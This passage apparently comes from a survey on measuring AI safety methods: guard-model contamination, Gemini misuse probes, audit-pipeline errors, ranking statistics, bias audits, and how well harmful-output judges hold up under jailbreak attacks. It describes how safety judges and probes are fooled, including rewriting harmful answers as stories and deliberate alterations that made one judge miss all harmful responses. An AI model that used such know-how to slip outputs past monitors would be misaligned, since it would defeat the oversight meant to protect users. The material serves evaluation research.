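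Searching the training data would also help, but outsiders can do this for only some guards. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists WildGuard's training data as a named dataset of 86,759 samples and Qwen3Guard's as in-house. WildGuard also lost around 40 points or more on harmful prompts in Young's study. If a search found none of the public prompts in WildGuard's training set, contamination would seem less necessary to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, although WildGuard's base model could still have been trained on them.

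### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testing on data from a new source can by itself cause a large drop in performance. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the probe had an AUROC of 0.997. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On three other language models, leaving out datasets lowered the AUROC by 8 to 16.5 points compared with ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

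The probe could partly rely on recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89 percent of the time, and many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing the source was often enough to label the prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because there was also a gap on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin found no malicious prompts that appeared in more than one dataset, but near-copies within a dataset may still have raised the first score through mild contamination.

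AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests. When Fomin left each of them out of training, the probe caught 91 percent of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and 43 percent of those in HarmBench. This result is relevant to the guard-model dispute because a 48-point difference between two test sets can arise even when neither was in the training data.

Sometimes the definition of the task changes as well. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from ProtectAI had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data, and an F1 of zero on the requests in JailbreakBench. The paper treats this as evidence of memorisation. But Fomin found that the same detector flagged none of the plain harmful requests, 74 percent of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. ProtectAI built it to detect prompt injection, in which a text tries to override a system's instructions,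 and a plain request for a phishing email doesn't do that. The overlap is a good reason to distrust the perfect score, but the zero is to be expected from a detector used on a task it wasn't built for.

A finer labelling scheme can have a similar effect. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tested existing guard models on a benchmark with more detailed safety categories. Some scored below 30 percent F1, and even guards that were competitive on well-known benchmarks performed poorly.

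### Seeds and automated search in the Gemini project

Google's work on probes for Gemini is a better-documented case, because the researchers reported how much their tuning achieved. They trained each probe design 100 times with different seeds, which set the random starting values. Keeping the seed that did best on the development set, rather than the median seed, cut the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but the median cut was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered far more. With median seeds, the best design had a test error 3.9 points lower than the mean linear probe's.

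The 0.8-point gain is real, since Kramár and colleagues measured it on prompts that had played no part in choosing the seed. If they had chosen the seeds by test error instead, the apparent gain would have averaged 2.1 points. The extra 1.3 points could be overfitting, but the test prompts were deliberately of different kinds from the development prompts, so some seeds may truly have suited them better. To distinguish the two, one could split the test prompts at random, choose a seed on one half and measure it on the other. If the seed kept its advantage, the advantage would be real rather than luck, and the development set would be missing something.

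Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from a simple attention probe. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting probe and the best possible one. The final design had a weighted test error of 2.53 percent, compared with 3.53 percent for the ordinary attention probe.

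The results fell short of the search's own scores. The researchers attribute a large early improvement partly to noise, because some seeds happened to score well on the measure the search was optimising. They reduced this adaptive overfitting by training each design with several seeds before scoring it.

Distribution shift also affected the results. The search did not count errors on jailbreaks, and an early design it produced missed 42 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 2 percent for the ordinary attention probe. That design still had a lower weighted error than the attention probe, because it missed 8 percent of long attacks while the attention probe missed 88 percent. The final design missed 11 percent of jailbreaks. A fresh development set of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because it would also have left out jailbreaks.

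In a related search, the scoring at first counted a missing response as a success, a flaw that the researchers fixed.

### Practical tests

A fresh set of examples is the most useful test, but only if its makers closely follow the original procedure, with the same sources, labelling instructions and share of harmful cases. The easiest way to get one is for a benchmark's makers to hold back part of the data from the start. For some benchmarks, it is impossible to make a comparable set later. For example, nobody can go back and collect more jailbreaks that users wrote in 2022, and newer ones would reflect newer attacks.

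When the recipe can't be repeated, an evaluator can compare cases of equal difficulty. Suppose a method is right on 95 percent of easy cases and 50 percent of hard ones. It scores 86 percent on an old set that is 80 percent easy and 59 percent on a new set that is 20 percent easy. Nothing is wrong with the old score, because accuracy on easy cases is the same in both sets, as is accuracy on hard ones. If the method instead scored 95 percent on the old easy cases and 75 percent on the new ones, the evaluator would have reason to suspect overfitting or contamination.

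The difficulty ratings must not come from a method that may have memorised the old cases. People can provide them, as paid labellers did for the new ImageNet photographs. A guard model released before the old benchmark was published can also help, if it is good enough to tell easy cases from hard ones.

Paraphrasing test cases takes less work than writing new ones, but it tests only whether a method depends on the exact wording. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark for attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The first version used a small pool of handwritten templates, and the paper's detector had an AUROC of 0.997 on it. The detector might have memorised the templates, so the second version used paraphrases written by a language model. One variant of the detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on both versions, while the full detector did worse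 than chance on one type of attack. Even the variant that scored the same on both versions could have memorised how the conversations unfold, which paraphrasing doesn't change.

Changing a test without changing its cases is an even weaker check for memorisation. Young found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1 point across seven sets of instructions and took this as a sign of true understanding. But a guard that had memorised the prompts would be just as stable, because the prompts stayed the same.

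Removing test items that overlap with the training data can shrink a test set considerably. Kramár and colleagues compared the requests hidden in their 2,147 long attacks with the short attacks in the training data. They found matches for 1,711, which left 436 for a clean test.

Searching training data for benchmark cases gives weaker evidence when it finds nothing than when it finds a match, because a search can miss cases. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a tool for finding and removing benchmark cases in the training data. The tool's first version failed on one benchmark because of a preprocessing error and mishandled another, in which short questions refer to a longer passage. A search for exact text would also miss paraphrases and translations.

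Reproducing a method from a short description, as in the experiments with 32-token summaries, tests whether a score depends on details of particular cases. The Gemini search partly passes an informal version of this test. Both AlphaEvolve designs that the researchers examined rely on using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, an idea that fits in one sentence and that the researchers had also found themselves.

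This test can't detect a scoring flaw, because an exploit may be as short as "Leave the answer blank." The test can also miss contamination if the new version is built on the same contaminated language model.

### When the audit is wrong

All of these tests need software that edits prompts, runs methods and reads their answers, and an error in that software can create a drop or hide one. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) documents such errors in its own study, which checked five safety benchmarks with two language models by editing the questions. A model's score should stay the same when only the format of a question changes, but on most benchmarks it should change when the subject does.

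They found five classes of failure:

- **Edits that never arrived.** On two benchmarks, one of the format changes never reached the models. The researchers had updated one program but not the separate one that did the scoring, so the edited prompts were identical to the originals. The benchmarks would have looked perfectly stable.
- **Unreadable answers.** On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the software could read only 44 percent of one model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. When an edit changed how the model phrased its answers, the score changed too.
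- **Scoring that measured the wrong thing.** On CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotypes, one model's accuracy of 99 percent looked like excellent fairness. It meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
- **Misleading error margins.** An early version of the analysis treated the original and edited questions as unrelated samples, although each edited question had an original to compare it with.
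- **Ambiguous results.** On BBQ, a test of social bias, swapping demographic groups did not change one model's score at all. The model may have been fair, or the test may not have been working, since the model was right only 34 percent of the time with three options to choose from.

While fixing the first problem, the researchers introduced a scoring error. The new scorer looked for two specific words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. It usually found neither and defaulted to the more common label, so the measured effect of every format change was exactly zero. The researchers noticed the error only because they inspected the underlying probabilities.

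Li and colleagues propose a checklist of six conditions that an audit should meet before anyone relies on it. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have met all six, because two of the conditions were still proposals, so their failure to do so doesn't show whether the benchmarks are valid. Li and colleagues also present only a single case study, and don't claim to know how common these failures are elsewhere.

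*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) takes a broader approach, checking a group of cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure, which gives 120 combinations of benchmark and failure. It records whether a failure is present separately from how much it changes the scores, because measuring the change takes a controlled comparison, which is not always possible.

The same errors could affect a study of guard models. If paraphrased prompts never reached the guard, its score would stay the same and it would seem free of memorisation. Unreadable answers are a known problem with guard models. When Young varied the instructions, 13 to 21 percent of responses from the guard Nemotron-Safety-8B contained no verdict that the software could interpret. An evaluator can check the text that the guard received, count the unreadable verdicts and read some of the raw outputs. It also helps to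 run the whole test on a guard deliberately trained on the benchmark. If the test doesn't detect contamination in that guard, a clean result for any other guard is weak evidence that it is uncontaminated.

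## When rankings change: noise, disagreement and real differences

Rolling-window probes caught many more long attacks on Gemini than plain attention probes did, but they did worse on most of the high-stakes test sets that McKenzie and colleagues used. This is a rank reversal: a change in which of two methods performs better when the context changes. The context includes the target system, the task, the kind of flaw and the conditions of use. An apparent reversal can have three explanations:

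- Noise: the scores are too uncertain to put the methods in order, so a fresh sample from the same context might also change the order.
- Different measures: the two tests don't measure the same thing. For example, one may count rude replies as unsafe while the other counts only dangerous instructions.
- Interaction: both tests measure the same thing, and each method really does suit a different context.

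More test cases will show whether noise caused the change in rankings. If the tests measure different things, the evaluator has to decide which one matters. Only an interaction between method and context is a reason to use different methods in different contexts.

### Four methods in three contexts

Suppose an evaluator tests four methods on 400 cases in each of three contexts, with the following accuracy and rank. (The numbers are invented.)

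| Method | Chat replies | Disguised requests | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% (1st) | 81% (2nd) | 62% (3rd) |
| B | 88% (2nd) | 84% (1st) | 60% (4th) |
| C | 84% (3rd) | 78% (3rd) | 74% (1st) |
| D | 80% (4th) | 75% (4th) | 70% (2nd) |

A leads B by 2 points on chat replies and trails it by 3 on disguised requests, but this reversal may be noise. If the methods' errors are independent, the 95 percent margins on those differences are about 4 and 5 points. The reversal between A and C is much better supported. A leads C by 6 points on chat replies, with a margin of 5, and trails it by 12 on agent transcripts, with a margin of 6.

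These margins can't show whether A and C swapped ranks because of an interaction or because the labellers used different standards in the two contexts. To find out, the evaluator could relabel both sets under one policy and score the methods again. If C still wins on agent transcripts and A on chat replies, different labelling standards can't be the cause.

### Agreement and reliability

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree:

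τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Four methods make six pairs. The rankings for chat replies and disguised requests differ only in the order of A and B, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The rankings for chat replies and agent transcripts match only in the order of A and B and the order of C and D, so τ is (2 − 4) / 6, or −0.33. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

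Kendall's W covers any number of rankings at once:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of rankings and n is the number of methods. To find S, the evaluator adds up each method's ranks, subtracts the average total from each total, and sums the squares of the results. The totals here are 6, 7, 7 and 10, with an average of 7.5, so S is 9 and W is 108 / 540, or 0.2. Identical rankings give a W of 1. Random rankings give 1/m on average, which is 0.33 here, so these three contexts agree no more than chance would predict.

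Unlike agreement, which compares different tests, reliability is how consistently one test would rank the same methods on fresh cases of the same kind. To estimate split-half reliability, an evaluator divides the cases into two halves, scores every method on each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Because each half has fewer cases than the full test, r underestimates the full test's reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for this, turning a correlation of 0.40 into a reliability of 0.57.

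A test's reliability depends partly on which methods it is ranking. A test that easily separates a strong method from a useless one may fail to separate two good ones. Low reliability also limits how closely two tests can agree. If they measure exactly the same thing with reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the expected correlation between their scores is √(r₁r₂). For reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, that is about 0.32.

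### Ten bias audits and ten models

The same statistics apply when evaluation methods rank target systems. Guey and colleagues used them to test whether their ten bias audits agree on which of the ten models are most biased. They rebuilt the audits in one program, using 268 items about 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items per audit. They converted the results to a common score, which is positive when a model favours men or follows the stereotype and negative when it favours women.

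The table shows the eight audits that detected bias. It leaves out BBQ and BiasAsker, which got mostly neutral answers. A dash means the estimated reliability was negative, which gives no evidence that the audit can rank these models.

| Audit | What the model has to do | Mean score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Work out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
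| OpinionQA | Answer a survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make yes/no decisions about people | 0.00 | – |
| BOLD | Continue a text freely | −0.04 | – |
| Reference Letters | Write a reference | −0.04 | – |
| Hiring | Choose between two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

The researchers' criterion for detecting bias is lenient because it averages the size of each model's score and ignores its direction. Random errors therefore don't cancel out, and they alone would push the average above zero. The evidence is firmer for Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab, whose mean scores kept the same direction in at least 95 percent of random resamples of the items.

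The audits did not agree on a ranking. Agreement between them (W) was 0.07, compared with an average of 0.12 for random rankings (p = 0.83). Mistral Large had the largest bias on four of the eight audits but the smallest on the hiring audit. This comparison covers nine models because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between the job candidates. Guey and colleagues suggest reporting refusals separately, since counting them as neutral or unbiased would be misleading.

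### Noise or different kinds of bias

With reliabilities this low, the audits would have disagreed even if they all measured the same thing. Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to test whether the disagreement came from low reliability or from the audits measuring different things. If the leading models were simply too similar to rank, a more varied group should make the audits more reliable and more likely to agree.

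Reliability rose for several audits: from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between audits did not rise. On the six audits that the researchers ran on both groups, agreement (W) was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, compared with a chance average of about 0.17. The researchers conclude that the audits probably measure different kinds of bias.

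This control is weaker than it looks, because most of the six audits were still unreliable. BiasLab and OpinionQA had reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13, so their expected correlation would be only 0.17 even if they measured exactly the same bias. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval had no usable reliability in either group. WinoBias and Hiring, the two most reliable audits, would have given the best test, but the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

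The direction of the scores is better evidence that the audits measure different things. Models tended to follow stereotypes when they wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, but to favour women when they had to pick a candidate. This difference alone does not imply that the rankings would differ, since every model could shift towards women by the same amount.

The published scores allow a direct comparison of WinoBias and Hiring on nine models. The two audits rank the models in roughly opposite orders by size of bias (τ of about −0.4), but τ is about +0.4 when the models are ranked from most male-favouring to most female-favouring. With so few models, neither value is clearly different from zero. If the pattern is real, the same models tend to lean more towards men in both audits, but the "most biased" models differ because results tilt generally towards men in one audit and towards women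 in the other. Across all eight audits, ranking by direction also gave a higher W than ranking by size (0.21, p = 0.09).

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age. On class, the audits again did not agree (W = 0.10, p = 0.82), and models picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions. On age, the agreement was significant (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but the analysis excluded three models that at least one audit couldn't score. The agreement was no longer significant when the researchers left out either of two pairs of audits that had produced mostly neutral answers on gender or on age. Leaving out audits also makes real agreement harder to detect, so the age result remains unclear.

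The study is too small to rule out weak agreement. With eight audits and nine models, W had to exceed about 0.23 to be significant. The reliability estimates are also very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for Hiring that runs from −0.54 to 0.97. The researchers built the hiring audit for this study and did not check whether their versions of the published audits reproduce the original results.

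Larger audits would help with the noise. To raise reliability from r to a target r*, an audit needs

k = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

times as many items. For a target of 0.8, Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. But more items won't make a hiring test and a pronoun test measure the same thing. A company choosing a model to screen job applicants should therefore put more weight on a reliable hiring test than on an average of all the audits.

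### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves that any two search algorithms, which look for the best option by trying options one after another, perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If one algorithm does better on some problems, the other must do better on the rest. This can seem to imply that ranking reversals are inevitable.

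A similar theorem holds for learning from examples, and a small case shows why. Suppose a judge has to label three new responses as harmful or harmless, and all eight possible labellings are equally likely to be correct. Whatever labels it gives, the judge gets all three right under one labelling, two right under three labellings, one right under three, and none right under one, so every possible judge averages 50 percent.

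In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concludes that, averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method with the worst score on held-out cases works as well as choosing the one with the best. Anyone who picks a method by its benchmark score is therefore assuming that the new problems are related to the benchmark.

The theorems do not show that reversals are common in practice. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, explains that the result for search holds for a set of problems only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. If an average weights some problems more heavily than others, all shuffled versions of the same problem must still have equal weight. For a judge, the equivalent would be a world where a bomb recipe is as likely to be harmless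 as a cake recipe. Real safety labels have more structure than that, so one judge can be better than another on every task anyone cares about.

But an evaluator can know that real problems have structure without knowing which method suits those problems. Wolpert argues that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from results on a few sample problems.

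### Averages and the choice of tasks

Which of the four methods in the table looks best depends on how the results are summarized. C has the highest average accuracy, 78.7 percent, although it comes third in two of the three contexts. A has the best average rank. Without the agent transcripts, B has the highest average accuracy, 86 percent. None of these summaries shows that A and C swap places.

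*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem in widely used benchmarks. SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, has eight tasks, so there are 70 ways to choose four of them. When the researchers ranked about 55 models on each set, six different models came first at least once. For the top three or top five, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another. Many of the models were variants of the same design, so noise may explain some of these changes.

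The model with the best overall score on a benchmark may not be the best at any single task. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the model with the highest overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list. An evaluator who cared about only one of those tasks would have done better to choose a different model.

Combining ranks instead of scores causes another problem. Suppose we add two weak methods to the table. They come last on chat replies and disguised requests but finish between D and A on agent transcripts. A falls from third to fifth on the transcripts, so its average rank becomes 2.67, while C's stays at 2.33. C overtakes A even though nobody has changed or retested either method.

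Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, connect this problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, by treating tasks as voters. No rule for combining rankings can always avoid the problem unless it lets one task decide everything or sometimes overrides a unanimous preference.

Average scores depend on how much each task counts, though not on which other models are in the table. Zhang and Hardt replaced some of each task's labels with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so the task counts for less in the average. They then searched for the share of random labels in each task that would change the overall ranking most. On SuperGLUE, where the tasks mostly agreed (W = 0.87), the shares they found reversed the order of 12 percent of pairs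 of models. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, where the tasks mostly disagreed (W = 0.18), they reversed 54 percent.

These are worst cases, since the search could randomise nearly all the labels in a task. When at least half the labels in every OpenLLM task had to stay intact, the search reversed only 13 percent of pairs. Still, the more a benchmark's tasks disagreed, the more its overall ranking depended on how much each task counted, and the relationship was strong overall.

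Adding speed or price to the comparison can leave no winner. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated accuracy, speed and brevity as three votes on which language model is better. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The same could happen to an evaluator comparing three judges on accuracy, speed and price. In such cases, Gordienko and colleagues recommend making a shortlist, then choosing by the criterion that matters most for the application.

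### When rankings are stable

Rankings often hold when the contexts are alike or the differences are large. The order of image classifiers hardly changed on the new ImageNet test set, although every score fell. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that language models already rank consistently on GSM8K and GSM-plus-mini, two closely related mathematics tests. In Gordienko and colleagues' study, votes among three measures of accuracy always produced a consistent order, while votes among one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so 81 percent of the time.

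The winner can also be more stable than the rest of the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions in cases where accuracy, speed and brevity gave a consistent order. The original winner beat every other model in 87 percent of the resamples, while the whole order stayed the same in 76 percent. An evaluator who needs only one good method can therefore accept some uncertainty about how the others rank.

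A small set of tasks can sometimes stand in for a large one. *The Benchmark Lottery* found that individual tasks in VTAB, a benchmark of image tasks, often disagreed substantially with the overall score. But the paper that introduced VTAB, *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019), searched every possible set of five tasks and found many that closely reproduced the full ranking. These sets also usually gave the right order for pairs of models that hadn't been used to choose them. Both findings can hold because a carefully chosen set can represent the whole benchmark even if most single tasks don't. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which is that the upper bound on ranking errors falls as the chosen tasks better cover the full range of tasks.

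The strongest recent evidence for stable rankings comes from Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They suspected that benchmarks disagree partly because some models have seen more training data resembling a particular test. They ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same extra training for each benchmark. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put 88 percent of model pairs in the same order on average, up from 76 percent. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

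Unequal preparation can therefore look like a real interaction. A guard model trained mainly on blunt requests might score lower than another model on disguised ones, then score higher once both have been trained on the same disguised examples. An evaluator who can tune the methods should compare them after tuning each on the same labelled cases, with equal effort. If the methods have to be used as supplied, the evaluator needs the ranking without extra training, because results after training show only how the methods could perform if tuned.

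The experiment is a limited guide to safety methods because it covered general language tasks and its models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many of the differences between them were large. Equal preparation also can't make two tests measure the same thing, so it would not settle whether the pronoun audit or the hiring audit ranks the models correctly.

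## Judges of harmful output

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of model responses. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HarmBench benchmark's judge was tested on 600 human-labelled samples. Other researchers then use the judge on different models, attacks and subjects, assuming its error rates will stay about the same.

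This assumption can fail because error rates depend on the outputs as well as the judge. A judge that treats an apology as a sign of refusal will do well on models that apologise when they refuse, but it may miss harmful answers from a model that apologises and then complies.

A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which two systems each give harmful responses half of the time, and a judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge reports rates of 46 and 60 percent because its balance of misses and false alarms differs between the systems. The paper also cites a real case in which two judges often marked a safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that mistake with other models.

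Judges can still do well on more than one fixed set. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses to jailbreaks. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, while JailMeter-Eva has 330 and no refusals. JADES was the most accurate judge on both sets, at 92 and 95 percent, followed by StrongREJECT at 90 and 93 percent. Each set came from the makers of one of the six judges, but JADES also came first on the set from a rival's makers. The other four judges ranked in broadly the same order on both sets.

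In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), HarmBench's judge, GPT-4 and ShieldLM also ranked in the same order of accuracy on two sets, although each was 3 to 9 points more accurate on one set than the other.

A judge can have high accuracy and still raise many false alarms. On JailMeter-Eva, where only 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, the judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5 percent of the time, but about a third of the responses it flagged were not successful jailbreaks.

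### Labels for 6,642 attack outputs

Judges did far worse in a study by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B). The five attack methods were asking directly, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N.

Most outputs of such attacks are refusals or irrelevant text, so labelling them all would have wasted most of the budget. The researchers therefore ran a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT on every output, and people labelled only the outputs it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts.

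The labellers scored outputs from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the output would not have worked. Despite this broad standard, only 1,437 of the 6,642 outputs were harmful, so StrongREJECT's precision on this sample was about 22 percent. The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.

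The researchers then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the outputs. Each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, so guessing would be right half of the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy of 57 percent according to the text and 53 percent according to a figure caption.

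Accuracy varied with each of the three things the researchers changed:

- **Attack and model.** HarmBench's judge was right on as few as 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, but on 58 percent of Gemma 27B's. Direct requests were among the hardest cases to judge for Llama but considerably easier for Gemma, so the effect of an attack depended on the model.
- **Model size.** Outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
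- **Subject.** Accuracy differed between categories of harm, and considerably between individual requests.

Changing the threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), depending on the attack.

These are changes in each judge's accuracy. The study does not test whether the judges' ranking changed, and its data could hardly settle that question. Each of the 20 combinations of model and attack has about 137 outputs on average, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 points for a single accuracy and 12 points for the difference between two combinations. Even the 13-point gap for HarmBench's judge is barely larger than the 12-point margin.

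### What "near chance" means

The title of the study suggests that safety judges are useless, but the result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. An attack produces 10,000 outputs, and a judge gives these verdicts:

| Output | Number | Flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 |
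| Harmless, but looks harmful | 800 | 560 | 240 |
| Harmful | 200 | 160 | 160 |

The judge is right about 94 percent of everything the attack produced. If an evaluator removes the refusals and keeps equal numbers of the other two kinds of output, the same judge is right only 55 percent of the time. But someone counting successful attacks relies on the judge's 720 flags, and only 22 percent of those are correct.

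Removing refusals probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the best judges in Mu's study were over 90 percent accurate on a set without refusals. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless output as harmful. Other judges are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so this set is harder to judge than one with only the refusals removed. The two studies also used different attacks and target systems, which may account for some of the difference.

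The filter also prevents the study from measuring how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, since nobody labelled the outputs it didn't flag. The study doesn't give the other judges' ordinary error rates on a full set of attack outputs either.

### How a search collects a judge's mistakes

Researchers usually compare attacks by their success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge labels harmful. Many attacks try each request repeatedly and count as successful if the judge flags any of the outputs, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake.

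If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose that a model never gives a harmful response, and that the judge wrongly flags only 1 output in 1,000. The apparent success rate then depends entirely on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per request | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|
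| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so comparing it with a single-attempt attack partly measures how many chances the judge had to be wrong. Some attacks also use a judge's scores to guide the search, which can steer them towards outputs that the judge misjudges, through the same selection effect as in tuning. Using a different judge for the final count helps only if the two judges make different mistakes.

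Genuine successes also accumulate with repeated attempts, so even a perfect judge would not make such comparisons fair. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89 and 31 percent. The first attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. In their own experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 unmodified requests 50 times, and a judge flagged at least one response for 83 percent of the requests. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31 percent for a single attempt and 88 percent for the best of 17 attacks.

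Schwinn and colleagues estimated the effect of judge errors by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision on that attack's outputs. In the case they highlight, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

They also looked at whether outputs became more harmful as an attack progressed. Neither the human ratings nor the judges' scores rose consistently. The later stages may still have made the attack more effective, because the sample contains only flagged outputs, and their average harmfulness could stay the same even if the attack produced them more often.

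Judge errors matter less when every system faces the same test and the differences between systems are large. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) ran the same 493 attacks on 79 models and scored the responses with both a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini. The two methods gave different success rates but ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean identical rankings), though two models with similar scores could still swap places.

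### Changing only the style

Outputs that don't come from an attack can also confuse a judge. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled responses, half of them harmful, each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99 percent of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful.

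The story style had the largest effect:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed, as stories | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 93% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 92% | 90% |
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 63% |

The false negative rate of HarmBench's judge rose from 12 to 36 percent on the stories. This judge would therefore rate a model that tends to answer with stories as safer than one that gives the same information plainly. Style changed the judges' accuracy, but their ranking by accuracy was the same in all four versions. When ranked by missed harmful responses instead, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 swapped places on the stories, but this could be chance because there were only 50 harmful cases.

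The order did change when Eiras and colleagues altered the responses deliberately to deceive the judges. Under one alteration, WildGuard went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate and missed all 50 harmful responses, while HarmBench's judge missed only 6 and became the most accurate. That difference is far too large to be noise. But a strong form of another alteration made HarmBench's judge miss 94 percent of the harmful responses. From these results, an evaluator could reasonably choose WildGuard only if they expect ordinary outputs and no attempts to deceive the judge.

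### Changing the definition of safety

Many evaluators write their own safety policy into a judge's instructions. A newspaper, for example, may need to allow descriptions of violence that a children's app would forbid. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow such policies. Ten were general language models and three were trained to judge safety.

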